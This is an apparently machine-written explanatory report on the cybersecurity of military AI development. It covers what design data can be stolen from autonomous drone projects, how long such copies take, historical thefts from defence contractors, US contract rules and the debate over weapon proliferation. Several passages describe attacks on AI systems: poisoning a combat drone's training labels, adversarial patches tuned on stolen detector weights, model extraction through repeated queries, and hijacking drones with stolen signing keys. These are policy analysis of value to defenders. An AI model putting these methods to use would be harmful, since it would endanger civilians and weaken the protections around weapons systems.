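# Cybersecurity of military AI development and the risk of leaked autonomous weapon designs

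## What can be stolen from an autonomous weapon project

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) uses nearly the same words in Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons. Much of what distinguishes an autonomous weapon from other munitions is information, and most of that is stored on the developer's computers: drawings, source code, a trained AI model, the images used to train it, and test records. Design data is the general term for everything a rival would need to copy or defeat the weapon.

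Data from an autonomous weapon project is hard to guard because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the owner may not notice for months. Intruders have stolen files from makers of military robots and aircraft since the late 2000s. Governments, especially the US government, have responded with security rules for defense contractors.

The same data also matters for weapons that are far from fully autonomous. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington research institute CSIS, found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield. But drones there could already recognise targets and steer themselves over the last stretch of an attack.

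### An imagined drone

Suppose a company of forty people builds a small attack drone, a quadcopter with an explosive charge. A soldier sends it towards an area. Its camera then sends images to a small onboard computer, a vision model on that computer marks the vehicles in them, and a control program chooses one and steers the drone into it.

Apart from the last step, in which nobody confirms the target, this is close to what CSIS describes in Ukraine. Developers there sell autonomy as a module that fits many airframes, made up of a compact chip with software and sometimes a camera. They start from open-source vision code and train small models on small data sets, so the models run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. The training images come from a company's own battlefield flights or from social media. Military authorities may also select images from their own stock and let the company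 train on them inside a protected military environment.

The imagined company therefore holds five kinds of design data and, besides these, the secret keys with which it signs software updates.

| What the company holds | Could a thief copy the weapon? | Learn to defeat it? | Tamper with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings and parts lists | Yes, the airframe and electronics | Partly: they show the sensors and radio | Only through a parts supplier |
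| Source code | Yes, the control program | Yes: it shows how the drone reacts when it loses a target or a signal | Only with a way to put altered code back |
| Model weights | Yes, the trained model, ready to run | Yes: the thief can try out disguises in private | Only with a way to put an altered file back |
| Training images | Slowly, by training a new model | Yes: they show what the model has never seen | Yes, if the change comes before training |
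| Test records | Hardly | Yes: they list the failures | No, though false records could hide a fault |
| Software-update keys | No | No | Yes |

An intruder only needs to read the project's files to copy the weapon or learn how to defeat it. To tamper with the weapon, the intruder also needs a way to put altered files back, or a key that makes altered files pass as genuine.

The hardware drawings are probably the company's least valuable secrets to someone who wants to copy the weapon. CSIS reports that adversaries in the war could reproduce hardware designs within weeks, and that encrypting the onboard software slowed them much more. The company's lead therefore lies in its code and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights file can run the model without repeating the training. Because the open-source parts are already public, a thief gains only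 the company's own changes and what the model learned from its private images. Whether a thief could build a working weapon from the stolen files is disputed, because the files do not provide the skill needed to make one.

A thief may gain more from learning to defeat the drone than from copying it. The US standards body NIST (2025) sorts attacks on AI partly by how much the attacker knows about the system, and theft increases that knowledge. An adversary who has the model's weights can test disguises for a truck on an ordinary computer until one works, instead of guessing how the drone will classify it.

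*CDUPatch* (2025) tested printed patterns designed to hide vehicles from drone cameras, and its results suggest how much an attacker gains from having a detector's weights. In digital tests on one set of drone images, the patterns suppressed 57.5% to 70.4% of detections when they were tuned on the same detector they had to fool, and 45.2% to 57.4% when they were tuned on a different one. The weights help, but much of the effect survives without them. The comparison probably understates what a break-in yields, because the paper used the same collections of images to train both the patterns and the detectors. A real adversary would have to steal those images too, or find similar ones.

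Tampering with the training images can do a different kind of damage. In *AI and International Security*, Ioana Puscas, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a hypothetical case in which a third party subtly changes the "enemy" and "non-enemy" labels in a combat drone's data. The drone then mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles, and its operators approve the strikes because they trust the system's high confidence score. A fully autonomous drone would have no operator to approve or refuse the strikes.

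The update keys may be the most dangerous item on the list, even though they are useless for building anything. A well-designed drone accepts new software only with a valid digital signature, a number that the developer computes from the file with a secret key and that the drone can check. A thief who has that key can sign any software. The thief would still have to get the false update to the drones through the developer's server or a ground station. But drones of one type share their code, so seizing control of one could amount to seizing control of all of them, as Puscas notes.

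### How long a copy takes

The weights of such a drone make a small file. Ultralytics publishes a widely used family of vision models. Its comparison *YOLO11 vs YOLO26* lists 24.8 and 25.3 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) for the "large" versions of its current models. Models built for pictures taken from drones are similar in size. *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026) compares several that have between 4 million and 28.9 million parameters. On small onboard computers, developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) did so in its tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small low-power computer, and the model still processed 24 pictures a second.

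The copying time follows from three quantities:

time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ line speed in bits per second

A model with 25 million parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, fills a 50-megabyte file, which an ordinary office line of 100 megabits per second can transfer in 4 seconds. A language model with a trillion parameters, also at 2 bytes each, fills 2 terabytes and would take about 44 hours to transfer over the same line.

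This difference in size affects how easily theft can be prevented. A company with a trillion-parameter model can limit its outgoing traffic and watch for large transfers, since copying the 2 terabytes at 1 megabit per second would take 185 days. At the same speed, the drone's model could be copied in under seven minutes, and the 50-megabyte transfer would look like an ordinary attachment or a minute of video. The model also fits on the smallest memory stick.

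The training images take up more space than the model. If the company has 100,000 of them at a megabyte each (a guess, for scale), they total 100 gigabytes and take a little over two hours to transfer at full speed. *Why would AI/ML and Data be targeted?*, an unedited draft chapter on the security of defence AI research, concludes that a thief is more likely to take the model than the data because the model is smaller and easier to get out.

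### Theft, leaks, tampering and hijacking

Theft is deliberate copying by someone with no right to the data, and it does not always involve the file itself. According to the same draft chapter, someone who can submit many pictures to a model and record its answers can use those answers to train an imitation. A leak is any escape of design data from its holder's control, including theft, an employee's disclosure, a folder left open on the internet and a drone that comes down intact behind enemy lines.

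Tampering means secretly changing a system's software, data or parts. An attacker can do this without taking anything, so a company that monitors only its outgoing traffic will miss it. Hijacking means seizing control of a weapon in use, for example by taking over its radio link. This can happen without a breach at the developer, though stolen source code or keys would make it easier.

Security specialists often divide attacks differently, into those on confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (the system gives wrong results) and availability (it slows or stops). Puscas uses this division for AI. A poisoned training set and a truck with a misleading pattern on its roof both count as integrity attacks, but they require different precautions from a developer, because poisoning requires access to the training data and the truck's owner can mislead the system without touching the developer's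 systems.

### Routes and actors

Design data gets out by five main routes: network intrusion, insiders, suppliers, captured hardware and carelessness. *Threats to the defense industrial base*, a survey of attacks on defence firms that Google Threat Intelligence Group published in February 2026, covers several of these routes. It reports that Russian-linked hackers concentrate on organisations that work with unmanned aircraft. Groups linked to China often begin with "edge devices", according to a summary by The Hacker News (2026). These are the firewalls, remote-access gateways and similar equipment that connect a company's network to the internet, and security staff often watch them less closely than they watch office computers.

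Most of the survey's evidence on insiders concerns people who arrive through the hiring process. SecurityWeek's *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns* describes North Korean IT workers who take jobs at defence firms, partly to spy and partly for the money. It also describes false recruitment sites, linked to Iran, that pose as aerospace and drone companies and infect applicants' computers. Attackers who contact employees through their private email bypass the employer's defences. Insiders might also leak information on principle. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats known software flaws as a technical problem with a definite solution, but insider threats and "ideological leaks" as open-ended problems.

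Suppliers are a risk because a drone maker has to send them part of the design. Captured hardware is a particular problem for cheap attack drones, which carry the model weights towards the enemy and do not always explode. Encryption helps, but the drone must be able to decrypt its own model to use it. Designs can also leak through carelessness, such as a storage folder with the wrong setting. The draft chapter warns that well-meaning researchers, who want others to be able to reproduce their findings, may also release models before anyone has considered their military use.

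States have the most patience for this kind of theft and the most use for a full set of files. Google's analysts attribute the largest volume of espionage against the sector to China. They can count only the attacks they detect, and Google sells security services, so their ranking is better evidence of where attacks occur than of how many there are. Criminals want ransom and may have no interest in drones, but a gang that copies a manufacturer's files before locking them can publish or sell the drawings. Politically motivated hackers steal to embarrass or cripple an opponent, sometimes alongside a state. The Record reported that two Ukrainian volunteer groups and Ukraine's military intelligence agency said they had taken design documents and source code from the Russian drone maker Gaskar.

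Armed groups are the least likely to break into a developer but perhaps the most likely to benefit from someone else's leak, since they have no laboratory of their own. A group that only wants a model that finds vehicles can download one, but the developer's private weights would be more reliable in combat conditions. The difficulty of intrusion may also be changing for all of these actors. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of generative AI as having reached industrial scale by May.

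### Classified information, CUI and the small firm

American rules for protecting the company's files depend on what kind of information they contain and for whom the company made them. Classified information is information that an executive order on national security, or the Atomic Energy Act, requires agencies to mark as classified and protect. A firm that works with it needs security clearances and approved systems that are cut off from the ordinary internet. The level below is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the National Archives' *CUI Glossary* defines as information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. DoD calls CUI "a control marking, not a classification marking". A firm may keep CUI on its own commercial network if that network meets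 certain security requirements.

Much of a weapon's design falls into this lower layer. One category of CUI, controlled technical information, covers technical information with a military or space application. The National Archives' *CUI Category* lists engineering drawings, technical reports, data sets, source code and executable code among its examples. UC Santa Cruz's guide for researchers, *Controlled Technical Information (CTI)*, adds test reports and design analysis. Model weights are not among the government's examples, though they arguably belong there as much as the code that runs them.

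Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) reports that Ukraine retrained publicly available models on classified data from the front. The imagined drone may likewise combine public material, such as open-source code and commercial drawings, with model weights whose quality depends on secret images.

Small firms hold much of this material because they do much of the inventing. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* traces many of that country's innovations, including autonomous drones, to small teams responding to military requests. In a larger American purchase, the forty-person company might be a subcontractor, supplying the prime contractor that holds the government contract. The company has suppliers too. Its circuit-board maker needs the board drawings, and its data labelers need to see the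 training images. Each firm in the chain may hold only part of the material, on a network with few or no staff to run it. Moving everything to classified systems would protect it better, but would require cleared staff and approved premises, and would greatly slow work on a model that needs constant retraining.

The CUI rules also leave a gap at the start of a project. Under the regulation reproduced by FindLaw, they bind private firms only through agreements with the government. The National Archives' definition excludes information that a firm keeps in its own systems unless it came from an agency or arose from work for one. If a company designs a drone with investors' money and looks for a military buyer afterwards, its drawings, code and weights may be neither classified nor CUI during the months when the company is smallest and least protected. Export law may still forbid sending them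 abroad, since DoD's *Export Controlled* page describes controls on unclassified technology and software too, but such a ban does little to stop foreigners from stealing them.

Whoever designates information as CUI must tell the recipients, but *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* (Kyzer, 2026) reports that contractors remain unsure which information they must protect and who has to identify it. Companies have complained to the Pentagon about inconsistent marking, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Government-wide rules for contractors that were close to completion in October 2026 would require firms to report breaches within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026). A subcontractor that has received an unmarked drawing may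 not realise that it has anything to report.

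## 2007–2015: Early thefts, a captured drone and the first contract rule

Starting in November 2013, all new Pentagon contracts required the contractor to protect unclassified technical files. By then foreign hackers had been copying such files from Pentagon contractors for at least six years. They targeted remotely controlled robots, drones and crewed aircraft, none of which was an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. But they stole drawings, source code and performance data, the same kinds of files that the imagined drone company holds.

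### QinetiQ North America

QinetiQ North America, the US arm of a British defence company, made robots, drones and software for the military. It was less than a tenth the size of contractors such as Lockheed Martin. Riley and Elgin (2013), in *China Cyberspies Outwit U.S. Stealing Military Secrets*, reconstructed for Bloomberg how hackers spent about three years in its networks. Their main source was e-mails and reports leaked from HBGary, a security firm that QinetiQ had hired in 2010. The hacker group Anonymous broke into HBGary and put its files online in 2011.

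QinetiQ first learned in December 2007 that hackers were stealing confidential files from the laptops of two people at its headquarters in McLean, Virginia. The warning came from an agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service who had come across the stolen data during another investigation. The agent did not name the hackers or mention that they were also attacking other contractors, which was classified. QinetiQ gave an outside investigator four days to look into the theft, and the investigator warned that the company was probably not seeing the whole intrusion. A month after the agent's warning, NASA reported that someone had tried to break into its network from a QinetiQ computer, but QinetiQ continued to treat each incident as a separate one.

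The hackers concentrated first on the division in Waltham, Massachusetts, that made drones and robots. In 2009 they spent 251 days going through at least 151 of its machines, cataloguing source code and engineering data. They sent out 20 gigabytes in small packets to avoid notice. That averages about 80 megabytes a day, which is little traffic for any company's network, but at that rate they could have taken the imagined drone's 50-megabyte model in about 15 hours.

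Riley and Elgin do not say how the hackers first got in, but they report that the hackers returned in March 2010 through the company's ordinary remote-access system, using the stolen password of a network administrator in Albuquerque. The password was enough because QinetiQ did not require a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code. The security firm Mandiant had spotted the gap months earlier and recommended a fairly cheap fix, which QinetiQ ignored. In four days the hackers searched at least 14 servers, with particular interest in the Pittsburgh office, where QinetiQ designed advanced robots. They also raided the computer of the company's technology control officer, which held an inventory of sensitive weapons technology and source code across the firm.

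QinetiQ also struggled to remove the intruders from its network. HBGary put detection software on more than 1,900 computers, but it failed to load on at least a third of them and missed known spyware on others. Some employees deleted it because it slowed their machines. By mid-June 2010 the investigators thought the network was clean. In September the FBI called to say that QinetiQ was losing data again, and the investigators found malicious software that had been there since 2009.

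The thieves' identity is less certain than most retellings suggest. Investigators blamed the Comment Crew, a Shanghai group that Mandiant identified in 2013 as a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Muncaster (2013), in *‘Chinese’ attack sucks secrets from US defence contractor*, noted that there was no explanation of how the investigators reached that conclusion. A second Chinese team may have taken part. Russian hackers had also been stealing from the company for more than two and a half years through a secretary's computer, so the missing files did not necessarily all go to China.

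The size of the loss is uncertain too. The 20-gigabyte figure comes from the company's own damage assessment of one episode. The larger claim is that the hackers compromised most or all of QinetiQ's research. It is based on how widely investigators found their traces and on the reasonable guess that intruders with years of access take what they want. Muncaster writes that terabytes left the company, but Riley and Elgin use that figure for the whole campaign against American contractors.

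QinetiQ seems to have lost little government business because of the breach. Several agencies investigated, and in May 2012 the Transportation Department awarded the company a $4.7 million cybersecurity contract.

### The robot that looked like Dragon Runner

The hackers also reached the computer of a specialist in the software embedded in the chips that control QinetiQ's military robots. In April 2012 the PLA showed off a bomb-disposal robot that Riley and Elgin described as similar to QinetiQ's Dragon Runner, a small tracked machine that soldiers use to inspect and disarm explosives.

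The claim became stronger in later accounts. Defense One's *The US Thinks China May Have Stolen Military Robot Designs* (2016) repeated the point about the resemblance and reported that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, wanted a study of Chinese robotics that would, among other things, identify know-how China had probably acquired by hacking. Jonathan Ray, who worked for the firm that carried out the study, told the commission in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017) that the Chinese robot was "likely reflecting the use of this stolen data". His testimony does not compare the two machines' parts or software, and his judgment seems to rest on their resemblance and the order of events.

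The order of events is open to argument. Army Technology's *Explosive Ordnance Disposal (EOD) robot* gives the PLA's account, in which a military engineering institute developed the machine over eight years. Defense Mirror's *China Unveils New EOD Robot* (2012) gives the same account, dated 24 April 2012, which would put the start of the work around 2004, some three years before the first known intrusion at QinetiQ. China already had some experience in the field. edu.cn's *Anti-terrorism Robot Developed in China* (2004) reports that a Shanghai university had just finished a one-armed, 200-kilogram bomb-disposal robot after more than four years of work. However, the eight-year figure is the PLA's own claim, and a project that began in 2004 could still have used files stolen in 2009.

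Dragon Runner's appearance was not a secret either. Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers developed the robot, says that the US Marines received twelve prototypes in 2004 and that buyers later acquired hundreds for bomb disposal in the Middle East. Anyone with photographs could have copied the outline. Besides, robots that must climb stairs, cross rubble and pick up a shell tend to have tracks and an arm, whoever designs them.

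How much the likeness should count depends on how often it would arise without theft:

odds of copying after seeing the likeness = odds before × (chance of a likeness if the designers used the files ÷ chance of a likeness if they did not)

As a rough guess, suppose designers with the stolen files would produce a lookalike 90% of the time, and designers without them 60% of the time. Someone who saw a 50% chance of copying before seeing the robot would then raise that to 60%. Better evidence would come from inside the machine, such as the same programming errors or an odd part that served no purpose in the Chinese version. Nobody has published a comparison of the two machines' internals.

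Stolen files can also be used to find ways to attack the original weapons, which would not produce a lookalike to display at a test ground. Noel Sharkey, a robotics specialist at Sheffield University, told Riley and Elgin that the chip designs could help China test ways to take over or defeat American robots and drones, by setting the chips up on a simulation board and attacking them there.

Hackers also targeted drone makers more widely in these years. Ray cites a security company's 2013 report on a two-year Chinese campaign it called Operation Beebus. Of the 261 attacks the company uncovered, 123 reportedly targeted American drone companies. A manager of the investigation believed the campaign had largely succeeded, but that belief does not establish what, if anything, was stolen.

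### The F-35 and its suppliers

In April 2009 Gorman, Cole and Dreazen reported in the Wall Street Journal that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the design and electronics of the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter, a crewed stealth aircraft and then the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programme. Lockheed Martin led the programme, and several other large firms and many smaller ones built parts of the aircraft. The reporters' sources were current and former officials, six of whom confirmed repeated break-ins dating back to 2007 or earlier.

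The hackers had entered through weaknesses in the networks of two or three contractors. They were interested in the aircraft's design, performance statistics and electronic systems, and they got into the system that diagnoses maintenance problems in flight. They did not reach the most sensitive material, including the flight controls and sensors, because the programme kept it on computers not connected to the internet. They encrypted the data as they removed it, so investigators could measure how much was taken but could not read it, and its exact contents may never be known.

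Lockheed rejected the story. International Business Times' *Lockheed says F-35 classified data not breached* quotes Lockheed's finance chief, Bruce Tanner, as saying that the newspaper was wrong about successful attacks and that, to the company's knowledge, nobody had ever breached its classified information. A Pentagon spokesman was "not aware of any specific concerns", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Did hackers break into a top-secret USAF program?*. But an unnamed defence official told the Associated Press (2009) that hackers had breached the programme nearly two years earlier, though without compromising anything classified. These accounts seem to conflict on whether a breach occurred, but Lockheed and the official agreed that the classified material was safe.

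The Pentagon gave the same assurance six years later, after documents from the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden put the Chinese theft at "many terabytes". According to *Pentagon says classified data on U.S. F-35 jet fighter program remains secure* (Shalal, 2015), the F-35 office said the documents merely rehashed a 2010 incident that had compromised only unclassified data and would not harm the programme. China denied stealing anything. It is unclear from the public record how the 2010 incident relates to the 2007 and 2008 break-ins, or how many separate thefts there were.

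The evidence against China was partly circumstantial. Investigators linked the intrusions, with what one person called a "high level of certainty", to Chinese internet addresses and to digital traces familiar from earlier attacks. Gorman and colleagues warned that attackers can easily disguise their location.

### Su Bin, the broker

In the Su Bin case, by contrast, one of the participants confessed. Su, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, owned an aviation company called Lode-Tech. Prosecutors first charged him with conspiring with two unnamed hackers in China to steal information on military projects from Boeing and other contractors, according to Defense One's *US arrests Chinese aerospace exec in hacking conspiracy* (2014). They said the scheme took place between 2009 and 2013. The targets included the F-22 and F-35 fighters and the C-17, a large military transport aircraft.

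Canadian police arrested Su in June 2014 at the request of the United States. A Los Angeles grand jury then indicted him on five counts, including theft of trade secrets connected with the C-17. Su pleaded guilty, and in 2016 a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. The Justice Department's chief national security lawyer, John Carlin, described the hackers as members of the PLA Air Force.

The court papers describe how Su and the hackers divided the work. The hackers broke into company networks, often with deceptive e-mails, and sent Su lists of the files and folders they could reach. Su, who knew the aircraft business, advised them on which people and companies to target, chose the files worth taking and translated some of them into Chinese. Without his expertise, they could have wasted months on the wrong folders.

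Su and the hackers also wrote reports for the eventual beneficiaries on what they had obtained and what it was worth. Su admitted that he wanted to profit from selling the data, and prosecutors said that he had tried to sell some of it to state-owned Chinese companies. The case was therefore hard to classify as either spying for a state or ordinary crime, because the hackers were military and Su, the broker, worked for money.

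The FBI built its case largely on the conspirators' own e-mails. In one, the hackers claimed to have taken about 630,000 files on the C-17, totaling about 65 gigabytes. They were reporting to a sponsor and had reason to exaggerate, and the guilty plea does not prove every figure in their reports. The court did not have to decide whether the theft had improved any Chinese aircraft.

### Iran and the RQ-170

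Some losses began outside computer networks. On 4 December 2011, Iran announced that it had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. Days later, state television showed the aircraft, which appeared almost whole. American officials acknowledged losing a drone, and President Obama asked for it back, but Iran refused.

Iran and the United States have never agreed on how the drone came down. An Iranian engineer told the press that Iranian specialists had jammed its communications and then fed it false satellite-navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. A University of Texas team showed in 2012 that false signals could steer a small civilian drone off course, but military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate. Ray attributes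 the drone's loss to interference with its navigation, without weighing the American account.

Whatever the cause, the episode drew attention to how a drone behaves when it loses contact with its operators. According to Ray, Chinese authors followed the case, and in 2013 Chinese researchers published a study of the X-47B, an experimental American combat drone. They thought its critical weakness was that it would return to base if it lost contact or became confused, so they proposed using electronic interference and better camouflage to make it abandon its mission. The study did not require stolen files, but anyone who had stolen the drone's control software could have checked whether the researchers were right.

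Iran said it had extracted the RQ-170's data and would build its own version. In May 2014 it displayed a copy beside the captured original, and that November it released film of what it said was the copy in flight. It later presented a family of smaller, armed drones with the same tailless shape. Many outsiders at first suspected the 2014 aircraft was a mock-up. Doubts that Iran could make such a drone fly largely ended in February 2018, when Israel shot one down in its own airspace and Israeli officers said its design derived from the RQ-170.

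Independent analysts have mostly concluded that Iran copied the RQ-170's shape but not the whole aircraft. Several Iranian versions are smaller than the original and use different engines. There is no good public evidence that Iran reproduced the sensors or the materials that help the RQ-170 avoid radar, and photographs can't show whether it did. Even with a nearly complete aircraft to study, the shape was easier to copy than the rest. The resemblance is still stronger evidence of copying than it is for the Chinese robot, because Iran had the original and boasted of copying it.

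A company's firewall can't prevent leaks from captured aircraft, which have become far more common with the small drones used in the war in Ukraine. Once an aircraft is captured, its protection depends on the safeguards its designers built into it.

### Why classified networks were not enough

American officials had long treated the classified network as the main boundary to defend. In the F-35 case, the thieves apparently did not breach it. The programme had isolated its most sensitive files, but the thieves still took terabytes of other data. Officials mostly classify documents one at a time, by the damage each would do if it leaked. A drawing of a bracket does little harm alone, but thousands of such drawings, together with test results and parts lists, can save a rival years of trial and error.

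At a U.S. Senate hearing on 19 June 2013, Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, said he was reasonably confident that the F-35's classified information was well protected but "not at all confident" about the unclassified information, some of which he said was being stolen at that moment. When a senator asked whether this made the aircraft more vulnerable, Kendall replied that the main harm was that the stolen data reduced the cost and time adversaries needed to develop their own designs. The officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal in 2009 had worried more that the data would help an enemy defend against the aircraft. Kendall's remark is good evidence that thinking among senior officials had changed, but weaker evidence of the size of the damage, because he gave no figure for the time saved.

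Breaking Defense (2013) noted that the theft was already publicly known, but that it was new for such a senior official to admit the harm in public. The press had reported a hack of BAE Systems, an F-35 subcontractor, six years before, and a leak earlier in 2013 had named two dozen other weapons programmes as compromised.

Secrecy had also made the defence harder. The attackers' existence was classified, so a contractor might have to defend its unclassified network without knowing about them. In 2007 and 2008 the Pentagon gave secret briefings on the attacks to about 30 companies, according to Riley and Elgin, whose source did not know whether QinetiQ was among them. The naval agent who called QinetiQ could not mention the wider campaign.

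### The 2013 rule

In June 2011, two years before Kendall's testimony, the Pentagon had proposed a contract rule that would have covered many kinds of unclassified information. Forty-nine companies, associations and others sent comments, many of them about cost and vague definitions, and the Pentagon narrowed the rule to the material it considered most important. The final version took effect on 18 November 2013 as an amendment to the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2013), or DFARS, the Pentagon's additions to the general US rules for government purchases.

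The rule protected unclassified controlled technical information, which includes military drawings and source code, so the robot software at QinetiQ would probably have qualified. The standard clause went into all new contracts, but its security duties applied only where a contractor's unclassified systems held or transmitted such information. Prime contractors had to include the clause in their subcontracts, and subcontractors had to do the same in theirs. Universities and small firms were not exempt, and cloud providers counted as subcontractors. Existing contracts did not change.

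The clause imposed two main duties:

- **Safeguards.** Contractors had to apply a list of controls from a large catalogue published by NIST, the US standards body. A firm that left one out had to explain in writing why it did not apply or what equivalent protection it used instead. NIST SP 800-171, a list written for contractors, later took the place of this selection.
- **Reporting.** Contractors had to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about incidents that might have compromised the protected information, including those at their subcontractors. They also had to keep copies of the affected data for 90 days, so that the Pentagon could assess the damage if it chose to.

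The Pentagon estimated that the rule would affect 6,555 contractors, fewer than half of them small, and that each would file five incident reports a year, for a total of almost 33,000. In the proposed rule, it had assumed one report per company every two years, but it raised that estimate tenfold after experience with a voluntary reporting scheme. One respondent put its own figure at about 70.

The rule was weak on checking compliance, and several respondents complained that it provided for no oversight or certification. The Department of Defense answered that the office administering each contract had to make sure that the contractor had "a process in place", and that audits would be at the discretion of the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract. The rule added no penalties. The department also would not consider alternative or superior safeguards when choosing between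 bidders, so a firm could not expect to win work by spending more on security than its rivals.

The Pentagon showed this restraint partly because it wanted companies to report break-ins, and it promised that a properly reported incident would not by itself count as proof of poor security. It also judged a much longer list of controls excessive for unclassified information. Small firms had warned that even the shorter list might drive them out of defence work. The Pentagon replied that a firm's size did not excuse a failure to protect the data, and gave a rule of thumb that security costs a small firm about 0.5% of its revenue.

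The rule therefore relied on contractors to identify and correct their own weaknesses. QinetiQ had known about its remote-access problem for months before the hackers used it. Under the new clause, a gap like that could have put a company in breach of contract, but only if a contracting officer checked for it or hackers found it first.

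## From 2015: The argument over whether a stolen design spreads the weapon

Frank Kendall told the Senate in 2013 that stolen data saved America's adversaries time and money, but he did not say how much. The amount matters for autonomous weapons because one break-in at a drone maker could arm several states and militias if thieves can turn the stolen files into working weapons. If the files are nearly useless without the people who wrote them, the weapon does not spread. Scholars have defended both views since 2015. Those who expect easy spread tend to write about small drones, while the doubters take most of their evidence from stealth fighters.

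### Cheap parts and copyable software

AI and robotics researchers announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* at a conference in July 2015, and it has gathered more than 34,000 signatures. The signatories predicted that if any major military power pressed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race would be virtually inevitable and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Autonomous weapons don't require the expensive, hard-to-obtain materials that nuclear weapons do, so the signatories expected major powers to mass-produce them cheaply, and terrorists and dictators to buy them on the black market.

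Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, added theft to that argument, which had not depended on it. They argued that sensors and weapons largely determine what a system can do, but that autonomy itself is a matter of software, which is "effortlessly copied" and which hackers can steal over a network. They therefore doubted that the leading countries could keep their technical edge for long. They thought any country already developing remotely controlled armed drones could obtain autonomous weapons of some military value. They counted ten such countries in 2016, up from two in 2001.

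Altmann and Sauer did not expect the copies to be as good as the originals. A professional army wants weapons that are reliable, comply with the laws of war and can face a comparable opponent. A militia can manage with less. Altmann and Sauer thought it was "already doable" to make a remotely controlled drone fire when a simple program recognised a pattern. Grey and black markets might also supply militias with better systems than they could build. Hamas, Hezbollah and Islamic State had all used armed drones by then, but the paper gives no example of anyone using stolen autonomy software and bases its argument about theft on the nature of software.

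### UN guiding principle (f)

Governments have acknowledged some of these risks. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, adopted eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. They had agreed on ten of them the year before, according to the disarmament group Article 36 (2019).

Under principle (f), which a UN (2022) working paper reproduces, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, "appropriate non-physical safeguards (including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing)", and the risks of proliferation and acquisition by terrorists.

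This is weak as a security rule. It is not binding, refers to no technical standard, provides for no inspections, and does not mention design data. A state could satisfy the wording by protecting a drone's radio link while its supplier kept the source code on an open server.

A treaty might have gone further. In October 2026 the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). At the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. American and Russian opposition kept a treaty mandate out of the final decision, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The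 conference instead told its expert group to keep drafting rules until 2028 and to recommend whether they should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

Principle (f) therefore remains advice for now. The experts could write a stricter version into their text, but the CCW decides by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block it. Enforcing it would be even harder. Altmann and Sauer, discussing how to verify a ban, thought no state would let outsiders inspect the software that runs its weapons. States would probably also refuse to let inspectors check how well they guard that software.

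### What a thief cannot download

Lindsay (2015), in *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, argued that American officials had overestimated what China gained from hacking. He wrote that China struggled to turn even legally obtained foreign data into a competitive advantage, let alone petabytes of stolen data. He blamed information overload and a compartmentalized bureaucracy, and thought the difficulty was greatest for the most sophisticated products, such as advanced fighter aircraft. Su Bin's hackers had found one way around the overload by letting Su, who knew the aircraft business, choose the files.

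Pu (2015), in *Article Review 38*, reviewed the longer article behind Lindsay's brief and largely agreed with it, but pointed out that China could cause the United States trouble without catching up. Similarly, stolen designs may help a country track an F-35 even if it could never build one.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli made a similar argument about drones. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they examined three types and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. In an extract in The Diplomat's *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they estimated that a single large drone, such as the American Reaper, needed 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground. It also needed satellites and other aircraft to be of much use. They concluded that drone strikes would not proliferate.

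That forecast has held up for only some drones. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, Kreuzer reviewed ten years of drone use and found that large strategic drones had spread little while small tactical ones had spread widely. A soldier can fly a quadcopter without a satellite or a ground crew of hundreds. Kreuzer was checking his own 2014 forecast, but the war in Ukraine supports his finding.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) gave the fullest account of why stolen designs are hard to use. A state copying a design needs "absorptive capacity", meaning laboratories, test sites, precise machine tools, trained workers and experience from earlier projects. Car makers could switch to making aircraft engines in the First World War, but modern weapons require skills and machines that no civilian industry has. Three screw heads sticking out slightly from the surface of a stealth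 aircraft can make it visible to radar.

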